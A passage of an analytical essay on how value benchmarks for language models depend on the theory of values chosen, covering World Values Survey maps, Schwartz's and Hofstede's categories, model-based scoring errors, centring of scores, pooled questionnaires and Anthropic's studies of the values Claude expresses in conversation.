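
According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), every model except Talkie was in the self-expression half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further into that half than even Sweden. Talkie, which was trained only on texts from before 1931, was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

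This is useful evidence that current models, whichever country they come from, give unusually secular and individualist answers to these questions. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of their values, because the standard map uses only about ten of the survey's questions. One of the questions left out is whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, so the answers to it don't affect where a country or a model appears on the map.

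Models can also have the same position on the map even though they answer differently. Suppose an axis were the average of two questions, one on trusting strangers and one on signing petitions. A model that scored 1 for trust and 0 for petitions would have the same position as one that scored 0 and 1. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) calls GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 "near-twins" because they are so close together on the map. Readers would need the individual answers to tell whether the two models answer nearly alike or differ in ways that cancel out.

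Some loss of this kind is inevitable on any such map. Mohammad Atari, who led the revision of the moral foundations, made a similar map by comparing a model's answers with the averages of 94,278 people from 65 nations. In an interview with IT Brief Australia, this kind of map is described as "a dimension reduction analysis", which compresses many differences into a few.

The compression works for countries because their answers to the map's questions correlate, but models' answers may not correlate in the same way. The happiness question is a particular problem because nobody knows what a chatbot's answer to it would measure.

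*The Economist* collected its answers in English, as Newstream reports, but using other countries' languages might not have brought the models' answers closer to those countries' own. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with survey answers from the corresponding populations. The judgments varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the differences between nations.

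Even a model that moved towards Nigeria on the map would resemble the average Nigerian on only about ten questions. It might still never mention obligations to extended family when someone asks for advice about money.

### Whether a broad theory absorbs what it omits

Defenders of a broad theory can reply that most omissions are harmless, because a missing value will usually fall under one already on the list. Good evidence supports this. When local researchers added items to Schwartz's survey, nearly all fell into existing regions, and three of the four dimensions in Bond's Chinese survey matched dimensions Hofstede already had. Ye and colleagues checked 512 real chatbot conversations, chosen from types likely to involve values, and found that Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of them.

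The 93% is less impressive than it looks. Ye and colleagues' method linked the average conversation to 47.6 of their own 123 values, so it links values to conversations very readily. A conversation also counts as covered if any value on the list is relevant to it, so one about nursing a parent is covered if benevolence is relevant, even if the person mostly wants to discuss reverence.

A better test would be whether a theory's scores predict the missing value. For filial piety, it could go as follows:

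1. People who hold the value write a set of test items for it.
2. Researchers score a large number of models on these items and on Schwartz's ten values.
3. They use half of the models to work out how best to predict filial piety from the ten scores, then try the prediction on the other half.
4. They compare its accuracy with the reliability of the new items, because no prediction can account for random error.

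Suppose 80% of the variation in models' filial piety scores is real and the rest is random error. If scores on Schwartz's ten categories account for 75% of the variation, his theory covers filial piety almost completely. If they account for 30%, a benchmark with only those categories misses real differences between models that make up half of the total variation.

The published figures don't show how much of the variation in rationality Schwartz's values explain. Rationality and universalism correlate at 0.47, so they share about 22% of their variation, but all ten of Schwartz's values together might account for far more. Ye and colleagues scored the same models on both systems, so they already have most of the data needed to test this.

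A substitute that passes the test once could fail it later. Current models that favour reverence for parents might also favour obedience, which would make conformity a good substitute. But if a company trained a model to respect parents and question every other authority, the substitute would fail for that model.

Researchers could also test the theory with pairs of replies. Suppose two chatbots advise the person with the ageing parent to keep the job, hire a good carer and visit every day, but one adds that the person should serve the evening meal themselves. Scorers using Schwartz's definitions might well give both replies the same scores on all ten values, including benevolence and conformity. If readers who care about filial piety consistently see more of it in the reply that mentions the meal, the ten scores leave out something these readers value. If they see no difference, this pair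 gives no reason to add a category.

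## How one theory biases the scores a benchmark gives

Messick's other main threat to construct validity is that scores can vary for reasons unrelated to what a test is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems partly tests reading, so a slow reader's mark understates how much algebra they know. Similarly, even if a value benchmark's theory lists benevolence and a chatbot expresses it, the benchmark's categories or scoring rules can make the chatbot's benevolence score too high or too low.

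### One label for each text

To score free text, someone has to decide which of the theory's values it expresses, and designers often leave this to a language model. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this with Schwartz's ten values. They asked 21 models to rank the three best-fitting values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value. The main results exclude one model that returned too many unusable answers. The other 20 ranked the right value first 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time.

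About half of the models' wrong first choices (50.9%) were neighbours of the right value on Schwartz's circle. The figure would have been about 24% if the models had only been overusing the labels they chose most often. The table shows four confusions that recurred across models.

| Value in the text | Value that models chose instead | How often | How often they made the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
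| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

One-sided mistakes skew a benchmark's totals, while mistakes that happen about equally often in both directions partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice about ageing parents. Half express universalism, such as "Everyone deserves decent care, whatever their children earn", and half express benevolence. The 20 models recognised universalism 47.5% of the time and benevolence 81.8% of the time. At those rates, a scorer would record about 56 replies as benevolence, 25 as universalism and 19 as something else. The chatbot would appear to favour people close to home by more than two to one, even though its advice was evenly split.

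Some of the models' mistakes may be reasonable readings of the texts. Two people also labelled each text, and they chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, even though they could consult definitions and examples and the models had only the names of the values. But doubtful labels don't explain most of the errors. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the right answer, the models' first choice was still right only 70.6% of the time.

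Models also differed a great deal. Gemma-4-26B was right 85.9% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A benchmark that switched from one scorer to the other could report a different profile for a chatbot whose replies had not changed.

Scorers would probably do worse on ordinary conversations, because these texts were unusually clear. Chetvergov and colleagues had two language models label 43,165 texts and kept only those on which the two agreed, about a third of them. One of these models could also answer that a text expressed none of the ten values, an option the 21 models in the final test didn't have. It gave that answer for 12% to 31% of the texts, depending on which value the other model had chosen.

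Even a perfect scorer will distort the results if it can give each reply only one label. Suppose every reply from a chatbot appeals slightly more to benevolence than to conformity, as in "She'd love to have you there, and it's what a good son does." The scorer would record benevolence every time, and the chatbot would score zero for conformity even though every reply expresses it. Letting the scorer rate the strength of each value separately would avoid this.

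Using fewer categories reduces mistakes. When Chetvergov and colleagues combined the ten values into Schwartz's four broad groups, the models' first choice was in the right group 82% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from having fewer options, because random guessing would be right 26% of the time with the four groups and 10% with the ten values. Over half of the mistakes crossed from one group to another. As a result, the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

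### Scores relative to a respondent's average

Researchers often centre the scores from Schwartz's survey, which means subtracting a respondent's average rating from each of their scores. A centred score therefore depends on every category in the questionnaire. In this example, a chatbot first rates four values, then rates the same four and two more.

| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Tradition | Patience | Honesty | Average |
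|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ratings | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | | | 4 |
| Centred | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | | | 0 |
| Six ratings | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Centred | +0.33 | +0.33 | −2.67 | −0.67 | +1.33 | +1.33 | 0 |

The chatbot gives tradition a 4 both times, but adding patience and honesty to the benchmark lowers tradition's centred score from 0 to −0.67. Tradition would therefore appear to be of average importance to this chatbot if the benchmark omitted those two values, and below average if it included them. Omitting a value can thus distort the scores of the values that remain.

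Centring corrects for respondents who rate everything highly, but it also removes any real difference in how much respondents care overall. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, gave several questionnaires to 17 language models. On one, the Life Values Inventory, Yi-6B got the maximum score of 1 for all 14 values and GPT-3.5 got 0.6 for all 14. After centring, both would score 0 on all 14. That result would be fair if the two models merely use the scale differently, but misleading if one of them gives more weight to all 14 values in its advice.

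Centred scores also add up to zero, so when one rises, others have to fall. Even if models' ratings of ten values were unrelated and varied equally, centring would produce a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11, between any two of them. With four values it would be −0.33. A weak negative correlation between centred scores is therefore poor evidence that two values conflict.

Ye, Xie and colleagues found that the models' uncentred scores for Schwartz's values almost all rose and fell together, although his theory predicts that some should move in opposite directions. Centring the scores didn't produce the predicted pattern either. This suggests that models' tendency to rate everything highly isn't the only problem with giving them these questionnaires.

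### Translating survey questions into Schwartz's values

Zhang and colleagues scored 106 models on Schwartz's ten values. They used five language models to classify which of those values each World Values Survey question measures, and took the majority answer.

One question is about how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues describe this agreement as a sign of high confidence. But Schwartz counted the item on true friendship in his own survey as benevolence. Under the models' labels, someone who answers "very important" gets the maximum score on this question for both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle, and no points for benevolence.

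Such labels could affect the main results. Zhang and colleagues' main table lists stimulation as the strongest value for nine of the 12 closed-source models. The question about friends can't explain that by itself, but other questions may have similar problems. Recalculating the scores without the doubtful labels would show how much those labels affect the results.

Zhang and colleagues scored people with the same labels, so some of the errors cancel out when they compare models with people, but not where models and people answer differently. If models are more likely than people to call friends very important, the labels turn this into a difference in stimulation and conformity.

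A majority vote of the five labelling models is more accurate than a single model only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly decides whether a question measures stimulation 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it will still be wrong 30% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues found eight confusions that recurred across models, so some shared mistakes are likely. Four of the five labelling models were also among the 106 models being tested.

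The scoring also assumes that a question measures the same value in every country. Regular prayer may express conformity in a village where everyone prays and self-direction in a city where hardly anyone does. Each question counts equally towards every value it is assigned to, regardless of how closely it relates to that value. The scoring also spaces the answer options evenly, so the friends question gives 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0, but people may see a much larger difference between "not at all important" and "not very important" than between the top two answers.

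The published formula for people's scores doesn't include centring, and this affects how the groups of respondents look. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five types. They call one of them, about 24% of respondents, the "Quiet Conformist" because its members score low on all ten values, even though those values include conformity and they list self-direction as the type's dominant value. Centring would remove the low average and leave only these people's priorities, so the type might disappear or need a different name.

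Researchers could test the labels on people using earlier rounds of the World Values Survey, which included a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They could use the labels to score respondents on each value from the other questions in those rounds, then compare those scores with the same respondents' scores on Schwartz's questions. If the two scores for stimulation barely correlated, the labels would be measuring something else.

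### Which theory predicts safety

People may use a value benchmark to learn whether a chatbot is safe, and the choice of theory can affect how closely values seem related to safety. Ye and colleagues tested this with the same 17 models, all from 2023 or 2024. They collected the models' replies to 100 prompts from a safety dataset instead of using questionnaires. A language model broke each reply into short statements of what the speaker cares about. A second model, which they had trained for this, judged whether each statement supported or opposed each value. They averaged its judgments to score each of the 17 models.

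Ye and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from these scores which of two models rated higher on SALAD-Bench, an existing safety benchmark. They trained it on nine models, used four others to choose its best version, and tested it on the last four. They repeated this with 30 random divisions of the 17 models.

| Scores used | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Hofstede's six dimensions | 86% ± 14 |
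| Schwartz's ten values | 73% ± 16 |
| Both | 76% ± 19 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Hofstede's lead is surprising, since he meant his dimensions for countries and his survey had proved unreliable among the Cardiff students. But the lead is small, because four models make only six pairs and 13 percentage points is less than one pair per test. The 30 tests also reused the same 17 models, so they provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests would.

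Adding Schwartz's ten scores to Hofstede's six gave the classifier more information but made its predictions worse. Schwartz's longer list may again have been a disadvantage because the classifier had so few models to learn from.

Someone who tested only Schwartz's values could conclude that values are only loosely related to safety, when the weaker prediction may be due to his particular list. The prompts could also make values in general look more closely related to safety than they are. They came from the dataset behind the safety benchmark, so a model that refused dangerous requests could have received both a high safety rating and a matching value profile for the same refusals. This problem affects both theories, so it doesn't obviously favour Hofstede's.

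Ye and colleagues' classifier counted high scores for individualism and power distance against a model's safety, and a high score for long-term orientation in its favour. They suggest that developers could use such findings to make models safer. But a correlation across 17 models doesn't show that making a model less individualist would make it safer. The same safety training may have reduced both individualism and willingness to answer dangerous requests.

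### When a description becomes a standard

A score can be accurate and still mislead if people treat a description of values as a standard for judging them. Schwartz's theory doesn't rank benevolence above power, so a benchmark that adds points for benevolence and deducts them for power uses a ranking that its designers added. It would mark a chatbot down for helping someone negotiate a promotion, and readers may assume that this ranking comes from the theory.

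LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system's answers with.
2. A benchmark for ethics would need answers that are morally correct.
3. Philosophers disagree about which moral claims are true and about what could make them true.
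4. In practice, the answers come from the people who write or label the questions.
5. So the benchmark measures agreement with those people, not how ethical the system is.

They recommend talking about values instead of ethics because values always belong to someone, so designers have to specify whose values they are using. This is good advice for value benchmarks if "values" means what people consider important. But "values" can also mean what is worth valuing, which may not vary from person to person, and a realist would say that it doesn't.

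One objection is that people agree about many easy cases, even if they disagree about hard ones. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and a benchmark could test whether a chatbot agrees. The ETHICS dataset follows roughly this approach, with scenarios chosen because people strongly agree on them. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, as the earlier example of a slave-owning society shows, but few people would need a complete theory of ethics to trust that torturing someone for fun is wrong. The objection works well for a test of minimum standards, but it doesn't justify a single score that ranks chatbots on their advice about ageing parents.

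Other benchmarks also depend on human judgment. For example, doctors label the X-rays that researchers use to test diagnostic software. When doctors disagree, a biopsy can later show which of them was right. There is no comparable test for moral judgments, although further argument can sometimes change people's minds for good reasons.

A company can avoid much of the problem by publishing its own standard and testing whether its chatbot meets it. The benchmark then measures compliance, and anyone can criticise the standard separately. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept such a test, because it doesn't claim to show that the chatbot is ethical.

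In research on steering models, Zhang and colleagues used a prompt to raise the power score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.44 to 0.85. They also tried to raise scores for tradition and lower those for stimulation and universalism. The method doesn't show which of these changes would be an improvement, so the choice of standard needs a separate argument.

### Noise that would affect any theory

Some errors in value scores have little to do with the theory. A model may answer the same question differently on different days, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over many answers and wordings. Averaging doesn't reduce the distortions described above, because a scorer that mislabels universalism as benevolence in 30% of replies will have the same error rate however many replies it scores.

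In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how much a model's answers can vary even when the theory stays the same. They gave four small models two tests based on Schwartz's values: a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire with a six-point scale, and a set of 1,613 dilemmas with two possible actions each. Each model answered every question ten times. The table gives the share of questions on which it changed its answer at least once.

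| Model | Portraits | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

This measure is strict, because a model that gave its usual answer 95% of the time would still change its answer at least once in ten attempts on about 40% of the questions. Even so, GLM4-9B was completely inconsistent on one test and completely consistent on the other, although both tests use the same theory. Du and colleagues think the number of answer options may partly explain the difference.

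Repeating a question can miss some kinds of instability. Mistral-7B always gave the same answer to the same portrait, but after small changes to the prompts it kept that answer only 20.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for picking at random from six options. Llama-3-8B often preferred whichever action came second, so swapping the two options changed many of its answers. A benchmark that always put the benevolent action second would make this model look benevolent.

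Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind surveys that measure how closely a model matches a particular culture. The first is that the match is a property of the model, not of the test's design. The second is that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. The third is that prompts can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's perspective. They conclude that current survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

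If the first assumption fails, the answers are unstable, which is a problem for every theory. The second assumption matters more when choosing a theory, because models' answers may not correlate the way people's do. If a model shares a country's views on obedience but not on respect for customs, a combined conservation score would describe it badly. A theory whose categories matched the correlations in the model's own answers might describe it better.

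To find out how much of a result comes from the theory, researchers would have to change the theory and keep everything else the same. They could do it like this:

1. Collect replies from many models to the same prompts, with several wordings of each prompt and several replies to each wording.
2. Score every reply by two theories, using the same scorer and definitions of similar length.
3. Give both theories the same number of categories, for example by merging neighbouring values in Schwartz's theory until it has six, like Gouveia's.
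4. Choose a question that both theories can answer, such as which model is closer to a particular group of people who have completed both questionnaires.
5. Compare how often the answer changes when the theory changes with how often it changes when only the wording does.

Suppose the researchers score how closely models P and Q match the same group, with 1 as a perfect match.

| | Theory 1, first wording | Theory 1, second wording | Theory 2, first wording | Theory 2, second wording |
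|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Model P leads model Q by 0.10 under the first theory and trails it by 0.10 under the second. Rewording the prompts lowers all the scores by 0.04 but never changes which model is ahead. If the same pattern appeared with many pairs of models and many wordings, the theory would be the likely cause of the reversal. If rewording the prompts also made P and Q change places, the researchers couldn't attribute the reversal to the theory. A theory that merely raised every model's score by the same amount wouldn't matter, because the ranking would stay the same.

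Ye and colleagues' safety test comes fairly close to this design, because it applied several theories to the same 17 models with the same scoring method. But the theories had different numbers of scores, and the test didn't compare different wordings of the prompts.

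## The case for one theory, and benchmarks built on several or on none

A designer who builds a benchmark on one established theory can use the data and research that already exist for it. Suppose a chatbot scores 4.5 out of 6 for benevolence. If the score comes from the revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, anyone can compare it with the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Nobody could tell whether 4.5 was high if the designer had made up the list of values. Psychologists have also spent decades finding out which of Schwartz's items change their meaning from one country to another, and the designer of a new list would have to start that work from scratch.

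An established theory can also help researchers notice when a test isn't working. Schwartz predicts that people who care unusually strongly about obeying rules will care less than others about novelty. If a model's scores don't show this pattern, the questionnaire may not measure in the model what it measures in people. With a list of unrelated values, there is no predicted pattern to check, so the same failure would go unnoticed.

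### Models that reproduce Schwartz's circle

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on six language models. They gave each model all 57 items of the revised questionnaire in one session, and repeated this 300 times for each of five prompts. With only the standard instructions, the models did badly. Their answers hardly varied between sessions, and they rated items about the same value inconsistently. Among the 19 values, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, whereas people rank it 16th, and caring for people close to oneself 18th, whereas people rank it first.

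The results improved when the researchers told the models whom to imitate. One prompt asked for the answers of a person with a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The models rated that value highest, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle a little lower and distant values lower still, even though the prompt mentioned only that one. The other prompts supplied a name, personal details (age, gender, job and hobby) or a short character sketch that the model had written.

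The table shows how far the map of each model's answers was from the map for people, where 0 is a perfect match. These figures come from the runs that allowed some randomness in the answers.

| Model | Standard instructions | One value | Personal details | Character sketch | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
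| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The phrases in the one-value prompt came from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, so the models may partly have been matching similar wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 came just as close to the human map with its own character sketches, and Gemma 2 27B came slightly closer with only personal details. For the two Llama models, however, naming a value made most of the difference. All six models were also very likely trained on descriptions of Schwartz's theory, which could help them imitate it.

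In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) extended the test from values to behaviour. They used Schwartz's descriptions of his ten values to tell seven models what kind of person to imagine being, such as one who greatly values power. The models then answered his questionnaire and five others about behaviour and personality. The researchers compared the correlations between values and behaviour in these simulated people with those psychologists had found in real people. The two sets matched on average at 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for choosing which causes to support and 0.39 for helping and sharing.

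This measure compares the pattern of the correlations but ignores their size. Suppose that benevolence, tradition and power have correlations of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 with helping strangers among real people, and 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 among simulated people. The match would be a perfect 1, although values would have far more influence on the simulated people. A model that greatly exaggerates the influence of values could score very well.

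One result from the study suggests that caricature is a real concern. Yehudai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Their simulated populations most closely resembled real ones when a model with no assigned value represented these people. The average match on the structure of values was then 0.83, compared with 0.79 for an equal mixture of the ten value prompts.

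Yehudai and colleagues list their choice of Schwartz's theory as a limitation and leave open whether their findings would extend to other theories. A more basic limitation for benchmarks is that both studies mostly tested models that were playing a character. People usually ask a chatbot for advice without assigning it one, and the structure the theory predicts was largely missing when models were given the plainest instructions. The case for Schwartz's theory is therefore strong for research that uses models to simulate people. For a benchmark of ordinary chatbots, its main advantage is that designers can check whether the structure appears before they interpret the scores.

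### Several theories side by side

Designers who don't want to depend on one theory can use several. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online platform that scores 33 models on 27 dimensions: Schwartz's ten values, the five original moral foundations, six values that some of the same researchers earlier derived from language models, and six kinds of safety risk. If a model scores low on both Schwartz's tradition value and the authority foundation, the finding depends less on how either theory divides up values.

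The agreement is not fully independent evidence, though, because the two categories overlap and the same software interprets the replies for all four systems. A large language model describes the value that a reply expresses, and a smaller model trained for the purpose assigns that value to a theory's categories. If the large model mistakes a joke about obedience for praise of it, the error can affect the scores under both theories.

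The platform also generates its own test questions, choosing those that evoke values and bring out differences between models. One question compared learning by experience with traditional teaching. OpenAI's o3-mini favoured the creative approach, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 preferred the predictable one. Yao and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions gave very different models almost the same scores.

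Choosing questions this way makes a test more informative, but it exaggerates how much models differ in everyday use. The questions also change as new models appear, so scores from different years are comparable only if all the models answer the same version.

### Where the weights come from

By default, the platform ranks models by their average score across a theory's dimensions. Users can also choose their own weights and a different rule for combining the scores. The rules come from welfare economics, where they combine the welfare of different people into a verdict on a whole society. One rule, named after Rawls, counts only the lowest score. Another, named after Bernoulli and Nash, multiplies the scores together. Suppose models R and S have these scores:

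| | Tradition | Care | Self-direction | Average | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| S | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

R ranks first by the average and S by the other two rules, even though all three rules use the same values and scores. Omitting a value, as in the example of models M and N, gives it a weight of zero, which is the most extreme choice. Designers who include every value still have to decide how much a high score for care can make up for a low one for tradition.

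The usual reason for counting only the lowest score doesn't transfer well to values. In a society, the lowest score belongs to the worst-off person, who may have a complaint against everyone else. A value such as tradition isn't a person, so it can't have a complaint when a chatbot neglects it. A designer may still want a chatbot that neglects no major value, but needs a different reason for it.

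Weighting every value equally favors the values that a theory divides into more parts. With Schwartz's original ten values, universalism and stimulation each make up 10% of an average. His later list of 19 values splits universalism into three and leaves stimulation whole, so universalism makes up about 16% of the average and stimulation about 5%. Schwartz regards both lists as divisions of the same circle, so the weights changed without any discovery about which value matters more.

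None of the descriptive theories can supply the right weights. A designer could use the priorities of the average respondent in Schwartz's surveys, but would then be assuming that a chatbot ought to share them. And if two values are incommensurable, no choice of weights will be correct.

Yao and colleagues object that other benchmarks reduce incommensurable values to a single number, so their default average is an odd choice. Their option to let users set their own weights is more defensible, because it makes each user responsible for an explicit normative claim. Someone who wants advice about an ageing parent might give benevolence half the total weight, and a friend who disagreed could dispute that weight.

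The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, had already combined several theories from moral philosophy. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and everyday moral judgment. Each part has its own scenarios and answers, so good scores on all five don't show what a model would do when the theories conflict. For example, if keeping a promise to a parent meant losing a job that supports three children, utilitarianism might favour breaking the promise, while an ethics of duty might favour keeping it.

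Giving each part a fifth of the total would not be neutral either. A utilitarian thinks duties matter only because of their consequences, and so would give them no separate weight. Ross would object to any fixed weights, because he thought the situation determines which duty is more pressing. An average of the five parts can still summarise how often a model gives the expected answers, but it does not represent a position these philosophers could share.

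### Pooling 44 questionnaires

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ValueBench*, pooled 44 psychological questionnaires with 453 dimensions in total. They had a language model turn each questionnaire statement into a request for advice, so "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" became a question about whether one should live that way. Six models answered in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo rated from 0 to 10 how far each reply leaned towards "yes". In a random sample, people agreed with its relative ratings 80% of the time.

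Asking a chatbot for advice is a clear improvement on asking it to describe itself. Ren and colleagues found that a model's advice could contradict its own rating of a statement. Users are more likely to act on the advice than on the rating.

Pooling questionnaires also makes the benchmark less likely to miss a value, but many of the 453 dimensions aren't values. Some are personality traits, such as sociability, and others are beliefs about the world, such as the belief that fate determines what happens. Ren and colleagues define values as concepts or beliefs about desirable goals or behaviour, and applying that definition to every dimension would have shortened the list.

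The pooled questionnaires also overlap. Two are versions of a scale for the need for closure, roughly the desire for definite answers, and both measure the same five dimensions. The models scored very similarly on both, which Ren and colleagues present as a sign of consistency. This is fair, because two measures of the same thing should agree. But a count of the dimensions on which models tolerate ambiguity would include the same tendency at least twice, and Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, also in the pool, would add to the total.

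This double counting does little harm as long as readers look at each score separately, as Ren and colleagues do. But it would distort an overall average, because a concern that several questionnaires cover would get several times the weight of a concern that only one covers. A topic's popularity among psychologists is a poor reason to give it more weight in judging a chatbot.

Testing so many dimensions also produces false discoveries. Suppose two models don't differ on any of the 453 dimensions, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. About 23 dimensions would appear to distinguish the models, and someone looking for the most striking contrast would probably pick one of these. A theory that predicted where the models should differ would make this mistake much less likely.

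### Values that Claude expresses in conversation

Researchers can also skip the questionnaire and record which values come up when people use a chatbot. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with the company's chatbot, Claude. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended mostly on interpretation, not facts. Claude itself then labelled the values in the replies and produced a list of 3,307.

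Huang and colleagues report that all of Schwartz's values have an equivalent on the list, which also includes filial piety, a value that Schwartz's theory has only as part of conformity. This is good evidence that conversations can reveal values that a short list would hide. The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, which mostly concern how to do a job well and are less prominent in theories of human values.

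The result depends partly on Huang and colleagues' broad definition of a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. By that definition, a chatbot that gives a detailed answer about printers values thoroughness, though psychologists might call thoroughness a trait.

A list of values drawn from real conversations can also miss some. Huang and colleagues dropped more than half of the conversations because the replies were mainly factual, but a factual reply can express values too, for instance by mentioning the risks of a medicine before its benefits. They also removed labels that occurred in only one or a few conversations, which is a sensible way to protect users' privacy but makes the rarest values the most likely to be left out.

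Human checkers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but several labels can fit the same reply. When Claude tells someone to visit a parent every day, "filial piety", "family bonds" and "compassion" might all be accurate, and the choice between them affects the list. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to notice helpfulness because its training emphasised it. They also used short English labels for conversations in every language.

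How often a value appears depends on what people ask, so frequency doesn't measure how much weight Claude gives it. Three quarters of the values on the list each appeared in less than 0.04% of the conversations, or fewer than about 123. Claude may give filial piety great weight whenever someone asks about an ageing parent, but few people ask. A company can also collect this evidence only after people have started using a model, so it can't replace a test before release.

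Anthropic has also used the list to write scenarios in which a model can't easily satisfy two values at once, and compared the responses of twelve models from several companies. Testing every pair of the 3,307 values would be impractical, since there are almost 5.5 million, but this kind of test doesn't need a complete list or a perfect set of categories. If models respond differently to a conflict between honesty and compassion, their disagreement is informative whichever theory is used to classify the two values.

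### From thousands of values to four axes

Comparing two models on 3,307 values is hard, so Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduced them to 339 by hand and then to four axes. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together.

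| One end of the axis | Other end |
|---|---|
| Deference to what the user wants | Caution about possible harm |
| Warmth | Rigor |
| Depth | Brevity |
| Candor about uncertainty | Execution of the task |

On these axes, Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and most deferential of the three models, and Opus 4.7 the most cautious. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. The researchers adjusted for differences in what users asked and which values they expressed, which makes these comparisons better than raw counts.

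The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after these adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Two conversations with the same position on all four axes can therefore express very different values. For example, Claude might advise someone to honour a promise to their mother in one conversation and to put their own career first in the other, and be brief and warm in both.

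This kind of compression tends to favour common values. The variance of a present-or-absent label is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of conversations in which it appears. A value that appears in 23% of conversations has a variance of about 0.18, compared with about 0.0004 for one in 0.04% of conversations. Unless researchers rescale the labels, the common value has about 450 times as much variation to contribute to an axis. Filial piety would have almost no influence on the result, however much it mattered in the few conversations where it came up.

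The axes also imply oppositions that may not exist. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, but that depth and brevity could appear together in one conversation, as could candor and execution. A position in the middle of an axis could therefore mean that both values are present or that neither is, as with Inglehart's single line.

The differences between models are also small compared with the variation between conversations, as Anthropic itself says. Opus 4.7's average was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6's was 0.14 towards deference. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time.

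Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own replies and those of two closely related models. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out that some remains. It also points out that the profiles match what users and its own staff had noticed about the models. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, because Anthropic itself had described the models in similar terms. People could provide a better check by labelling a sample of replies in the original language without knowing which model wrote each one.

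### People and models sort the same statements

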